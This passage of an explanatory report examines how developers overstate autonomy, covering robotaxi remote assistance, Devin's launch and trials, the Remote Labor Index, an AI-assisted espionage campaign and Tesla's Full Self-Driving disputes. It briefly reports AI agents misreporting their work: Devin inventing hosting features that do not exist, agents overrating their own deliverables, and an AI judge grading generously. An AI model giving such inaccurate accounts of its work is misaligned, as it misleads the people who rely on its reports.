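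Remote control is a normal part of developing robots, since engineers can train a robot on recordings of a person operating it. A remote-controlled demonstration can also show accurately what the robot's hands and joints can do. It misleads when the audience takes it as evidence that the robot decides what to do.

### Robotaxis and remote assistance

Robotaxi companies also rely on remote assistance, in which people whom passengers never see help a vehicle from somewhere else. When a Waymo car encounters an ambiguous situation, its software sends a request to a pool of agents. An agent may, for example, answer a question or suggest a path around an obstacle before returning to the pool. The car continues to drive itself while it waits and can reject the suggestion. Waymo stated in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles.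 About half of its agents were in the Philippines.

Waymo published those figures during an investigation by Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. In February 2026 Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His questions included how often their vehicles received remote assistance, per mile or per trip, and how often the help changed what a vehicle planned to do. None of the seven companies gave a rate, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

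Asked how often their vehicles received remote assistance, the companies avoided answering in different ways. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, wrote that the frequency "varies". Tesla skipped the question and said that some answers would reveal trade secrets. May Mobility argued that companies do not measure assistance in a standard way, so its numbers could mislead. Motional reported that the share of its remote interactions involving unusual static obstacles had fallen from about 90% in 2022 to about 6%, but the total number of interactions could have gone up or down.

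Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is not material, because its cars resolve most of them before an agent answers. This is a fair objection to counting requests, but Markey had also asked for the share of sessions in which a person changed the driving plan, a figure that would have avoided this problem. In its letter, Waymo classed those figures as trade secrets but said that requests per mile had fallen materially over time.

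#### Why the number of agents is not enough

Seventy agents for 3,000 cars is one agent for about 43 cars, which sounds like very little help. But the number of requests that agents can answer also depends on how busy they are and how long each request takes:

requests answered per week = agents on duty × 168 hours × share of time busy ÷ time per request

Waymo reported more than 400,000 trips and four million miles a week. The table uses those round numbers with 70 agents. The figures in the first two columns are invented, though Waymo says an interaction typically lasts only seconds.

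| Share of time agents are busy | Time per request | Requests answered per week | Requests per trip | Miles per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 seconds | about 2.1 million | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 60 seconds | about 353,000 | 0.9 | 11 |
| 10% | 60 seconds | about 71,000 | 0.2 | 57 |

The same workforce could be giving five answers on every trip or one answer every five or six trips. A company might also employ spare agents for busy nights or emergencies, which would make its cars look more dependent on people than they are. Waymo's count of 70 includes a team that handles collisions and speaks to the police, but not the mechanics and other local staff who keep the fleet running.

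Seventy agents working around the clock provide less than two minutes of attention per trip, so they could not be secretly driving the whole fleet. This rules out an arrangement like the one alleged at Nate.

#### Advice and driving

All seven companies say that their agents mainly give advice and that the vehicle's software remains responsible for driving. Aurora's trucks, for example, have no function that lets a remote worker steer or brake. If nobody answers a request, the truck is supposed to pull over safely by itself. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme and, according to Waymo, confirmed that it followed the industry's guidance on remote assistance. The auditors also considered whether the agents were assisting the cars or driving them.

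Tesla allows the most remote driving. Its staff can take direct control of a robotaxi that is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla describes this as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a more limited tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

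The companies also argue that a human backstop is good safety practice. Waymo says that its cars may ask for more context even when they could confidently proceed, which it calls a helpful redundancy. This is a good argument, because if the public judged robotaxis only by how rarely they asked for help, companies would have a reason to make the cars ask less often, even when a second opinion would be useful. Presto could let its software make mistakes to see what it learned because a mistake meant a wrong burger, whereas a robotaxi's mistake could injure someone.

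But advice can still determine what a car does. Markey's report cites a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that a car can fail to reject bad advice. At some companies, humans also do more than advise. May Mobility's agents can approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, so there appears to be a human in the loop for those manoeuvres.

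Critics sometimes overstate the human role. In a letter to the transport secretary, Republican congressman Buddy Carter wrote that Waymo employs "remote vehicle operators" in the Philippines (Office of Rep. Buddy Carter, 2026). Many readers would take that to mean people driving American cars from abroad, which Waymo says its agents cannot do. Senator Markey distinguishes advice from driving, but argues that frequent advice would still undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. In March 2026 he asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate and said that he was preparing legislation (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

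### Where support becomes misrepresentation

One way to judge these products is to ask what would happen without their hidden staff. According to the government's account, Nate would have completed almost no purchases in early 2021. The first version of Presto's own system could not have processed any orders. If Waymo's cars work as the company describes, they would keep driving and pull over safely when they had to. Some passengers would be stranded, but the public does not know how many.

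Whether a robotaxi is "fully autonomous" depends on the task. SAE International's definitions allow a Level 4 vehicle to receive remote assistance because the vehicle still does the driving, so the phrase can accurately describe the driving. It overstates the car's autonomy in getting a passenger to the door to the extent that trips depend on a human agent.

Human support is legitimate when the people relying on the product roughly understand what the staff do. They don't need to know every detail, and a diner at a drive-through may not care who typed the order. A developer misrepresents the product when it denies that the support exists, reports a rate that appears to count all the human helpers but omits some, or lets an audience believe the machine made decisions that a person made. A developer can do this without intending to, as the negligence standard in the Presto case shows.

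Waymo has withheld the rate at which its cars need help from its agents, which is different from publishing a false one. It has disclosed that the agents exist, roughly how many are on duty and what they can do, and nothing in Markey's findings shows that the cars need help on most trips. But without the rate, outsiders cannot check whether the cars need help on one trip in five or one in five hundred.

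## AI agent launches and what later tests found

People stepped in during the task at Nate and Presto, but with AI agents, much of the human work comes before or after the task. Engineers choose a task that the agent can probably manage, write the software around it, discard failed runs and repair the result of one that nearly succeeds. The developer can then truthfully report zero human interventions during the run.

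### What launch claims leave out

Some developers announce that an agent works alone for hours, but an agent can do that without making progress. Others give the agent a job title, such as "AI software engineer", although an engineer's job includes finding out what the client needs and fixing whatever breaks later. Developers also claim that AI does a certain percentage of the work, which means little unless they explain what they are counting.

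Any of these claims is easier to support if the developer picks the task, and easier still if the failed runs go unreported. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that succeeds 15% of the time has an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a promotional video needs only one success. Viewers can't tell from that video whether the agent succeeds 15% or 95% of the time.

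The video can also end before anyone finds out whether the result needs minor fixes or a complete rewrite. It rarely shows the scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and ways to check its work. Scaffolding is a legitimate part of a product if customers get it too, but a claim is misleading if it relies on scaffolding that engineers built only for the demonstration.

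### Devin's launch and first trials

The start-up Cognition launched its coding agent, Devin, in March 2024. Wu (2024) wrote in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* that Devin could do engineering tasks requiring thousands of decisions and had completed real jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. On its blog, Cognition also called Devin the world's first "fully autonomous" AI software engineer. Wu did mention that Devin would complete tasks for people to review, so the company wasn't hiding that someone had to check the work.

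Wu reported that Devin had fixed 13.86% of the faults in a random quarter of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software. The previous best was 1.96% for systems that, like Devin, were not told which files to edit, and 4.80% for systems that were. The result was a large advance and a reasonable measure of autonomy on that task, but Devin, which had been described as "fully autonomous", still left about six in seven faults unfixed.

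Critics concentrated on a video of Devin doing an Upwork job. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* summarises their objections. The client wanted detailed instructions for running some computer-vision models on a rented Amazon server. Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the request, which didn't mention the instructions, so Devin did a different job. One of the errors it fixed on screen was in a file it had created. The words "road damage" in a search box suggested that someone had searched for a suitable job. 80 Level fairly points out that advertisers normally choose favourable examples. Shortening the request is harder to defend, because Devin had to meet the client's actual request for this to be a real job.

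A team at the research lab Answer.AI then spent a month trying Devin on its own work. Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, list all 20 tasks and their outcomes:

| Type of task | Success | Failure | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Do research | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analyse existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Change existing code | 0 | 5 | 0 |
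| Total | 3 | 14 | 3 |

Some failures wasted more time than Devin could have saved. One team member spent several hours trying to get a feature working with Devin, gave up, and wrote it by hand in about 90 minutes. Another asked Devin to set up several applications in a way that the hosting service, Railway, does not support. Devin spent more than a day trying and invented features that Railway doesn't have. A measure of autonomy based only on time spent working unattended would rate this attempt highly.

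The successes needed some help too. Devin moved data from the note-taking app Notion into a Google spreadsheet in about an hour, but the user had to set up the credentials by clicking through menus that Devin described. The team also counted a research task as a success even though some of the code was wrong, because they had wanted only a general idea of how to proceed.

The trial had only 20 tasks, so even if they had been a random sample of programming work, 3 successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 36%. They weren't a random sample, because the team chose jobs it needed done. Husain also complained that Devin struggled with Answer.AI's internal tools, which most customers would not have. But a second user got similar results. In December 2024, tuliren, an engineer at Liquid AI, gave Devin ten tasks at a cost of $212, and it completed one fully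 and one partially (*Testing Devin*, 2024).

Four months later the same engineer was paying $500 a month to use Devin on personal projects. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (tuliren, 2025) compares it to having three to five interns. Five was about the limit, because the engineer still had to finish Devin's work. So Devin was worth buying even though it was far from autonomous, and the number of such interns one engineer can supervise is a better guide to its autonomy than its job title.

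### Devin since then

Cognition's *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* reports that customers accepted and merged 67% of Devin's pull requests, or proposed code changes, up from 34% a year earlier. The review also says that Devin was best at clearly specified tasks that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. It couldn't complete an ambiguous project alone, and it usually did worse if someone kept adding instructions after it had started. Customers need to know these limits to use Devin well, so Cognition had a commercial reason to disclose them.

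Outside figures support the improvement. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, found that developers merged 70.4% of Devin's 83,590 public pull requests between late August and mid-October 2026. Many of the commits (saved changes) in those pull requests are in a developer's name, so the merge rate doesn't measure how often Devin completed a task alone. A merge also doesn't prove that anyone checked the code. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 merged pull requests by various agents in May and June 2026 and found that 44.3% had no human reviewer on GitHub. For Devin, the figure was 58.3%. Some people may have read the code without leaving a review. A high merge rate could reflect good code, human repairs or a lack of scrutiny.

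In *More Devins in More Places* (May 2026), Cognition said that Devin commits 89% of its engineers' code and that agents in Windsurf, another Cognition product, commit the rest. But Cognition's 2025 review said that coding takes up only 20% of engineering time, with planning and reviewing taking up much of the rest. If the time saved were proportional to the code committed, Devin would save about 18% of the engineers' time (0.89 × 0.20). The true figure could be higher because Devin also helps with planning, or lower if reviewing its code takes longer than reviewing a colleague's.

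The engineers also decide what Devin works on. Cognition says Devin can do most programming tasks that would take one developer three hours, and more complex work if users divide it into smaller tasks (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Dividing up a large project takes skill, and a percentage of committed code doesn't measure that work.

### The Remote Labor Index

Agents have also improved at other kinds of work, as *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) shows. The benchmark consists of 240 projects that professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Three people compare this work with the professional's version, and the agent passes if most of them think its work is at least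 as good and would be accepted by a reasonable client. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects it passes. Unlike the rate that Nate concealed, this one depends on quality as well as on finishing without help.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 41.3% in November 2026, about twice the 20.8% of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The 2.5% score and Answer.AI's 14 failures no longer show the limit of what agents can do.

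Better models account for only part of the increase, because the testers also improved the conditions. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. It also added a second agent as a critic, which inspected each deliverable and sent it back until it approved the work or the budget ran out. This helped because the working agents overrated their own output. These changes added no human help, and they were meant to avoid understating what the models could do. But the score measures a model with that scaffolding and budget, so a customer who uses the same model with less of either should expect worse results.

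The Center for AI Safety also found a way in which a developer could overstate autonomy by accident. It built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators and calibrated it on older models. On newer ones the judge was far too generous:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

In one architecture project, for example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was crude and malformed. An evaluator would have to open the 3D file to notice, and AI judges are still bad at operating that kind of software. The judge did rank the AI models in roughly the right order, so it could still be useful for tracking progress. But a company could honestly publish the judge's percentages as the share of work its agent can do and be wrong by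 a factor of two or three.

The index leaves out work that involves talking to the client or belonging to a team, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that Fable 5.2 could do 41.3% of remote jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three such benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on the benchmarks to track real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole professions. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, later tried six models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An agent can complete two in five well-specified commissions and still fall short of that standard, so a launch claim needs to make clear whether it is about completing commissions or meeting the standard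 for an employee.

### The AI share of an espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described how hackers had used its Claude model in an operation against about 30 organisations. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its claim that AI had done 80–90% of the work made headlines.

News reports disagreed about what the figure was a percentage of. TechTalks' *How Anthropic discovered and blocked an AI-orchestrated cyber attack* (2025) called it 80–90% of "the campaign", with a person stepping in only at critical decision points. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) applied it to the "intrusion lifecycle", from reconnaissance to the staging of stolen data. A campaign also includes deciding whom to spy on and why, and using the stolen data, so the figure could be right for the intrusions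 but too high for the whole campaign.

The unit of measurement matters as much as the boundary. In a hypothetical project, software carries out 1,000 steps of six seconds each, and a person makes ten decisions that take half an hour each. The software has done 99% of the work measured by number of actions, but 25% measured by time. It has done none of the work if only decisions about whether to continue count, because a person made all of them.

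PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that security critics were sceptical. The 80-90% figure warrants caution even if Anthropic counted carefully, because a model's developer can examine what people asked the model to do but can't easily see what they did elsewhere, which makes the human share harder to measure. The figure is also a share of the work, not a success rate, and TechTalks notes that the operation succeeded in only a small number of cases.

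It was awkward for Anthropic to admit that spies had used its product, but the figure also makes Claude look able to do most of a skilled team's work, so the company's motives don't settle the matter.

### Long runs and large teams

As models have improved, developers have claimed that their agents can work for longer. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can pursue ambiguous engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are agents that take on parts of a larger job. Devin's day on Railway shows that a long run proves little by itself. The time a job takes a person is also not always a good guide to how hard it is for an agent. The evaluator METR rates models by how long their tasks would take a person, and the Center for AI Safety accepts that this can work in coding. But on the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on the projects that had taken professionals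 longest.

A claim about a long run is stronger when the run has a definite product. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A computer can check whether a formal proof is complete, so nobody has to rely on an impression of quality. The models did not have to discover a proof, because mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s. To judge the run's autonomy, readers would also want to know how much groundwork people had laid and whether earlier runs had failed.

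Elapsed time can also make the effort look smaller than it was. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month. If all of them ran throughout, they worked for a total of 880,000 hours, which would take a single agent about a century.

### Prestige and the Navier–Stokes proof

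The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's agents proved that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A computer has checked the proof, and its correctness is not in dispute.

The dispute is over credit. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also been using OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before, and the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

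A proof checker can't settle whether people or the AI agents came up with the approach, because it only confirms that each step follows from the ones before. If Buckmaster is right that people supplied the approach, the agents still produced a valid proof, but "10,000 agents in 88 hours" leaves out one of the most valuable contributions. If OpenAI is right, the AI deserves more of the credit. To judge, outsiders would need dated records of what the company's staff knew and what they told the agents to try.

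Few customers will ever need a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but producing one brings a company prestige among researchers, potential recruits, investors and governments. Prestige can lead to sales, but pursuing it distorts claims in its own way. A customer who wants working software may not care how much people helped, whereas every human contribution to a discovery takes some credit away from the machine. Prestige also goes to whoever is first, so a company has a reason to announce early and to define the achievement so that nobody else has done it.

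Many launches combine both motives. "The first AI software engineer" describes a product and also claims priority, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs* pointed out that Cognition's demonstration appeared just as it announced $21 million in funding. A product's buyers eventually find out what it can do by using it, as Answer.AI did within a month, but using a proof doesn't reveal who had the idea for it.

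As a partial remedy, Google DeepMind proposed in 2026 that mathematical results be graded by how much the AI contributed. Announcements would then include the human share, and people could accurately describe joint work. One example is the proof for the case with no outside force, which Buckmaster and Alpöge released in November 2026 and Terence Tao described on his blog. That proof relied heavily on AI. But the accuracy of a grade depends on the account of the work it is based on. OpenAI and Buckmaster disagree about what happened, so they would presumably disagree about the grade, and a company grading its own result would have the same incentive as before to make itself look good.

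### Agent washing

Cognition was accused of exaggerating what a real agent could do, whereas agent washing means presenting ordinary software or a chatbot as an agent. Ordinary software follows steps its programmers set, while an agent chooses its next step based on what it finds. A buyer can often tell them apart by changing the task in a way the programmers probably didn't foresee, such as moving a field on a form or leaving out a document.

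Definitions of "agent" differ, so some cases are borderline. Suppose a program sends each incoming invoice through the same five steps and uses a language model to read the text. It could count as an agent under OpenAI's definition because it accomplishes a task on the user's behalf, but it would not under Anthropic's, which requires the model to direct its own process. A vendor that says "agent" without explanation may sincerely be using the broader definition.

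A company with a genuine AI agent can still get into legal trouble if it doesn't disclose how much human oversight the agent needs, as Debevoise warns, or if it repeats a supplier's unchecked figures, as Presto did.

Nobody knows how common agent washing is. The consultancy Gartner estimated in 2025 that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling AI agents were offering real ones. That number depends on how Gartner distinguished agents from ordinary software, and Gartner has an interest in making the market look risky because it sells advice to companies choosing between vendors. Some vendors that were agent washing in 2025 may also sell real agents now, since even a small company can build one on a model far better than any available then.

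## Driving levels and the two descriptions of Tesla's system

Buyers and regulators of AI agents have no common scale for autonomy, which makes it hard to compare what a developer tells each of them. Cars have had one, the SAE levels, since 2014. When California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Tesla how autonomous its driving software was, Tesla said it was Level 2, which requires the driver to supervise at all times. Tesla was selling the same software to the public under the name Full Self-Driving.

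### What Tesla told buyers and the DMV

Tesla introduced the name in 2016, and by March 2021 the package cost $10,000, Autoblog reported. The company's website described a system designed to make short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In January 2021 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said he was confident Tesla could achieve full autonomy as soon as that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability*.

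Tesla described its system much more modestly in its letters to the DMV. In November 2020 the company listed things that the test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD) could not recognise or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones and bad weather, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). In December Eric Williams, a Tesla lawyer, wrote that neither FSD nor Autopilot, the company's more basic package, "is an autonomous system", according to Carscoops. The main feature being tested was City Streets, which steers through intersections and town traffic. In a passage quoted in Electrek's *Tesla’s communications with DMV over Full Self-Driving are released*, Williams expected even its final release to stay at Level 2, because Tesla did not plan changes that would make the system responsible for the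 whole driving task.

In a call on March 9, 2021, California DMV officials asked CJ Moore, a director of Autopilot software at Tesla, about Elon Musk's claim that Tesla would reach Level 5 by the end of the year. Miguel Acosta, who ran the DMV's autonomous vehicles branch, wrote in his notes, "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ" (California DMV, *Public Records Act Request*, 2021). Tesla's staff said Musk was extrapolating from the rate of improvement, and they could not say whether that rate would be fast enough. They described the software as "firmly in L2".

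The notes also include a standard for leaving Level 2, under which drivers would have to interact with the system only about once every 1 or 2 million miles. The trial had by then covered just over 153,000 miles in 824 vehicles, 753 of them belonging to employees in the programme. Even if no driver had touched the controls over that distance, the trial would have been too short to show that the software met the standard. The notes are one official's summary, and they don't include the actual intervention rate.

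Tesla's answer also kept that rate out of the public record. Companies that test autonomous vehicles in California must report disengagements, which occur when the driver takes over or the system switches itself off. Tesla reported none for 2020, explaining that it "did not test any vehicles on public roads in California in autonomous mode", according to The Deep Dive. But Moore told the DMV that Tesla tracked failures and deactivations during the trial, which he called "disengagements". Tesla was collecting at least some of the data that a Level 4 developer would have had to publish.

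Electrek argued in 2021 that Tesla's accounts did not contradict each other, because a company can sell a Level 2 feature while planning a Level 5 one. Williams had told the DMV that Tesla would obtain any permits it needed before releasing features at Level 3 or above. Electrek's reading of the letters is fair, but it doesn't justify the product's name. Someone who paid $10,000 for Full Self-Driving in 2021 received software that needed constant supervision, along with a forecast that Tesla's own engineers would not endorse when a regulator asked.

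### Who decides the level

Tesla clearly overstated autonomy to buyers. Whether it also understated autonomy to the DMV depends on how one assigns the level.

California's statute excludes driver-assistance systems that cannot drive without a person's "active control or monitoring". The exclusion depends on what the car can do, and the DMV looked beyond Tesla's own account to assess this. Steve Gordon, its director, wrote that officials had held several demonstrations and consulted experts at the University of California, Berkeley, according to techyes' *Tesla fsd beta california dmv autonomous vehicle letter*. In a demonstration in November 2020, the car could not safely complete the whole driving task by itself.

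The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2021) thinks this approach defeats the purpose of the law. He points out that California has rules for testing autonomous vehicles with a driver on board, which would cover nothing if they excluded unfinished systems that still need a person for safety. Almost any early prototype would have failed the DMV's demonstration, including prototypes from companies that did apply for testing permits.

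Law professor William Widen and Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, reached a similar conclusion from SAE's text in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?* (2021). They relied on SAE's rule that a system's level depends on its maker's design intent, even for a prototype with a test driver. In a shorter version of their argument, *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (JURIST, 2021), they compared Tesla's website with the definition of Level 4 phrase by phrase. They matched "no action required" to the requirement that the system do all the driving and handle its own failures, "almost all circumstances" to an operating domain, and "the system is designed to" to design intent.

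They concluded that the test version was Level 4, or at least Level 3. If so, Tesla was breaking California's rules by letting customers try it in their own cars. Only a manufacturer's employees, contractors and designees may test an autonomous vehicle there, and Tesla did not appear to have the permit needed to release one to the public.

Widen and Koopman therefore accept that design intent determines the level. They object to a maker stating one intent to customers, filing a different label with the regulator and having the label decide the level. This is a good objection, but their evidence of intent came mostly from advertising, and Williams had also stated an intent when he wrote that the finished City Streets would be Level 2. They answered that Tesla might never issue a "final release" and could leave the feature in beta indefinitely. They also found no unambiguous statement to the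 DMV that the test version was Level 2, although Acosta's notes of the March call come close to recording one. To settle the question, a regulator would have to see the engineering plans, because the people who wrote the website and the letters had an interest in how the system was described.

If Tesla intended the software to drive without supervision, it was breaking the rules for testing autonomous vehicles, and if it did not, its advertising was misleading. The DMV accepted the Level 2 label and challenged the advertising.

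### The ruling on the names

The DMV began investigating in 2021 and later filed accusations against the licences that let Tesla make and sell cars in California. Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the name Autopilot since 2014 and Full Self-Driving since 2016, and had given its "implicit approval" by doing nothing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023). Tesla also invoked its right to free speech.

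An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and found against Tesla. The California DMV adopted those findings on December 16, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, which is openly hostile to Tesla but quotes the decision, reports that the judge concluded Tesla had used the ambiguity of "Autopilot" to mislead, but did not find the name plainly false. The judge found "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take that name literally, but in a passage MotorBiscuit quotes, the judge thought a reasonable consumer probably would believe that the car could travel safely without a driver's constant attention.

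Tesla also said that the website's "no action required" sentence described its plans for the future. The judge pointed to the present tense.

The judge proposed suspending both licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to stop using "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence. Tesla complied, and the California DMV closed the matter on February 17, 2026 (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla had already renamed its other package "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which satisfied the DMV. After more than four years, the agency had removed "Autopilot", the more ambiguous name, from the advertising but let Tesla keep "Full Self-Driving", which the judge considered unambiguously false, as long as it was qualified.

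Tesla also changed its products. In January 2026 it dropped Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada and replaced the $8,000 one-time purchase of FSD with a $99 monthly subscription. New customers there no longer pay thousands of dollars in advance for a capability that may arrive later. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* describes these changes and notes that Tesla still went to court, in a complaint dated February 13. A formal finding of false advertising could help plaintiffs in crash lawsuits, so Tesla had reason to contest the finding even after complying.

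Tesla argues in its complaint that the DMV never showed that any California consumer was confused. The company says it repeatedly warns in its manuals and marketing that the systems need supervision, and that nobody can buy or use them without seeing those warnings, according to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

Customers have had less success than the DMV in challenging Tesla's claims. In October 2026 a federal appeals court broke up a class action by drivers who say Tesla deceived them about self-driving. The court found no proof that all of them had seen the same allegedly false statement about the cars' hardware, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. It ruled on whether the drivers could sue together and did not decide whether the statement was false. The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider,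 Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reported.

### What drivers infer from a name

Some of the evidence on whether names like these confuse people comes from Tesla. Electrek reports that a polling expert the company hired for the DMV case found that roughly a third of buyers were at least partly confused about what the systems could do.

Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, tested how names affect drivers' expectations in *What's in a name?* (2020). The institute surveyed more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems, giving them the names but not the car brands or any description, and asked which behaviours would be safe while each system was on. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other four names (Super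 Cruise, ProPILOT Assist, Traffic Jam Assist and Driving Assistant Plus). Super Cruise was the only one of the five designed for hands-free driving, so drivers often overestimated Autopilot and underestimated Super Cruise.

Autopilot was also by far the most famous of the five. Some drivers may have been reacting to years of news about Tesla, in which case the same word on an unknown car would have had less effect.

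Singer and Jenness avoided that problem in a 2020 study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety by inventing the names. They briefed 90 people on a partly automated driving system and then had them drive a car equipped with it. Some heard the system called "AutonoDrive" in a briefing that emphasised what it could do, while others heard it called "DriveAssist" in a briefing that emphasised its limits. The AutonoDrive group was more likely to overestimate what the system could do and more willing to do other things while driving. But because the name and the briefing changed together, the name may account for only part of the difference.

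Neither study tested whether adding "(Supervised)" corrects the impression that "Full Self-Driving" gives. Tesla can also argue that owners learn quickly. *California Law Tries To Force Tesla To Rename ‘FSD’ Product* expresses doubt that people who have bought and switched on the system are confused about whether it drives by itself. That is plausible for an owner whose car has made an obvious mistake in the first week, but it is less reassuring about someone who borrows the car or is still deciding whether to pay for the software.

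### What Tesla asks of the utilities commission

The same two descriptions appear in a dispute over the ride service that Tesla markets as Robotaxi in the San Francisco Bay Area. In August 2025 the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in the state, opened a proceeding to write new rules for autonomous services, and it included driver assistance in the scope (CPUC, 2025).

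Tesla runs the service on a charter permit, the kind that limousine companies hold, and the person behind the wheel is legally the driver. Pat Tsen, a senior official at the commission, said in March 2026 that "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service," according to EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms*. Waymo therefore has much heavier reporting duties than Tesla. The table combines EVXL's account, Tesla's filings and Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements*.

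| Information | Waymo | Tesla's Bay Area service |
|---|---|---|
| Trip times and locations, miles driven | Reports to the commission | No autonomous-vehicle report |
| Stops that last over two minutes or need remote help | Reports to the commission | No autonomous-vehicle report |
| Citations and other incidents, trip by trip | Reports to the commission | No autonomous-vehicle report |
| Collisions | Reports to the commission and the federal road-safety regulator within one day | Reports serious crashes to the federal regulator |

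Waymo asked the commission to extend its quarterly reporting requirement to companies that carry passengers in Level 2 cars, and Uber asked for rules on how those companies market their cars. Tesla (2025) opposed both requests in a November filing. It argued that a Level 2 car is a different technology, which needs a driver ready to take control at all times. It said that giving such a car the reporting duties of an autonomous vehicle would "conflate distinct technologies" and "confuse consumers". It also argued that existing law was enough to govern marketing. Tesla thus warned that filing the same reports for both technologies might confuse consumers, although few passengers will ever read those reports. Yet it saw no need for the commission to stop companies from advertising both technologies in the same words.

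Waymo then proposed more specifically that no company should call a Level 2 service "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi". In a filing dated February 13, Tesla (2026) called this "wholly unnecessary". It argued that California already bans misleading advertising and that the commission has no authority over names, but it never defended "robotaxi" as an accurate description of a car with a driver. This is a more careful argument than the one EVXL reported, which was that Tesla had a right to keep using the terms.

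Tesla also used its Level 2 status for other purposes in the same filing. Waymo wanted passengers to consent before each trip in a Level 2 car. Tesla replied that under SAE's taxonomy the driver decides when to engage the system, so making the driver ask the passenger would conflict with how Level 2 works. Tesla also cited the San Francisco power cut of December 20, 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped in traffic because they were requesting more remote assistance than the company could provide. Tesla pointed out that its cars had completed every ride that day. Those cars had drivers, so the comparison shows an advantage of being less autonomous. In a footnote, Tesla described its service in Austin, Texas, as "an autonomous rideshare service".

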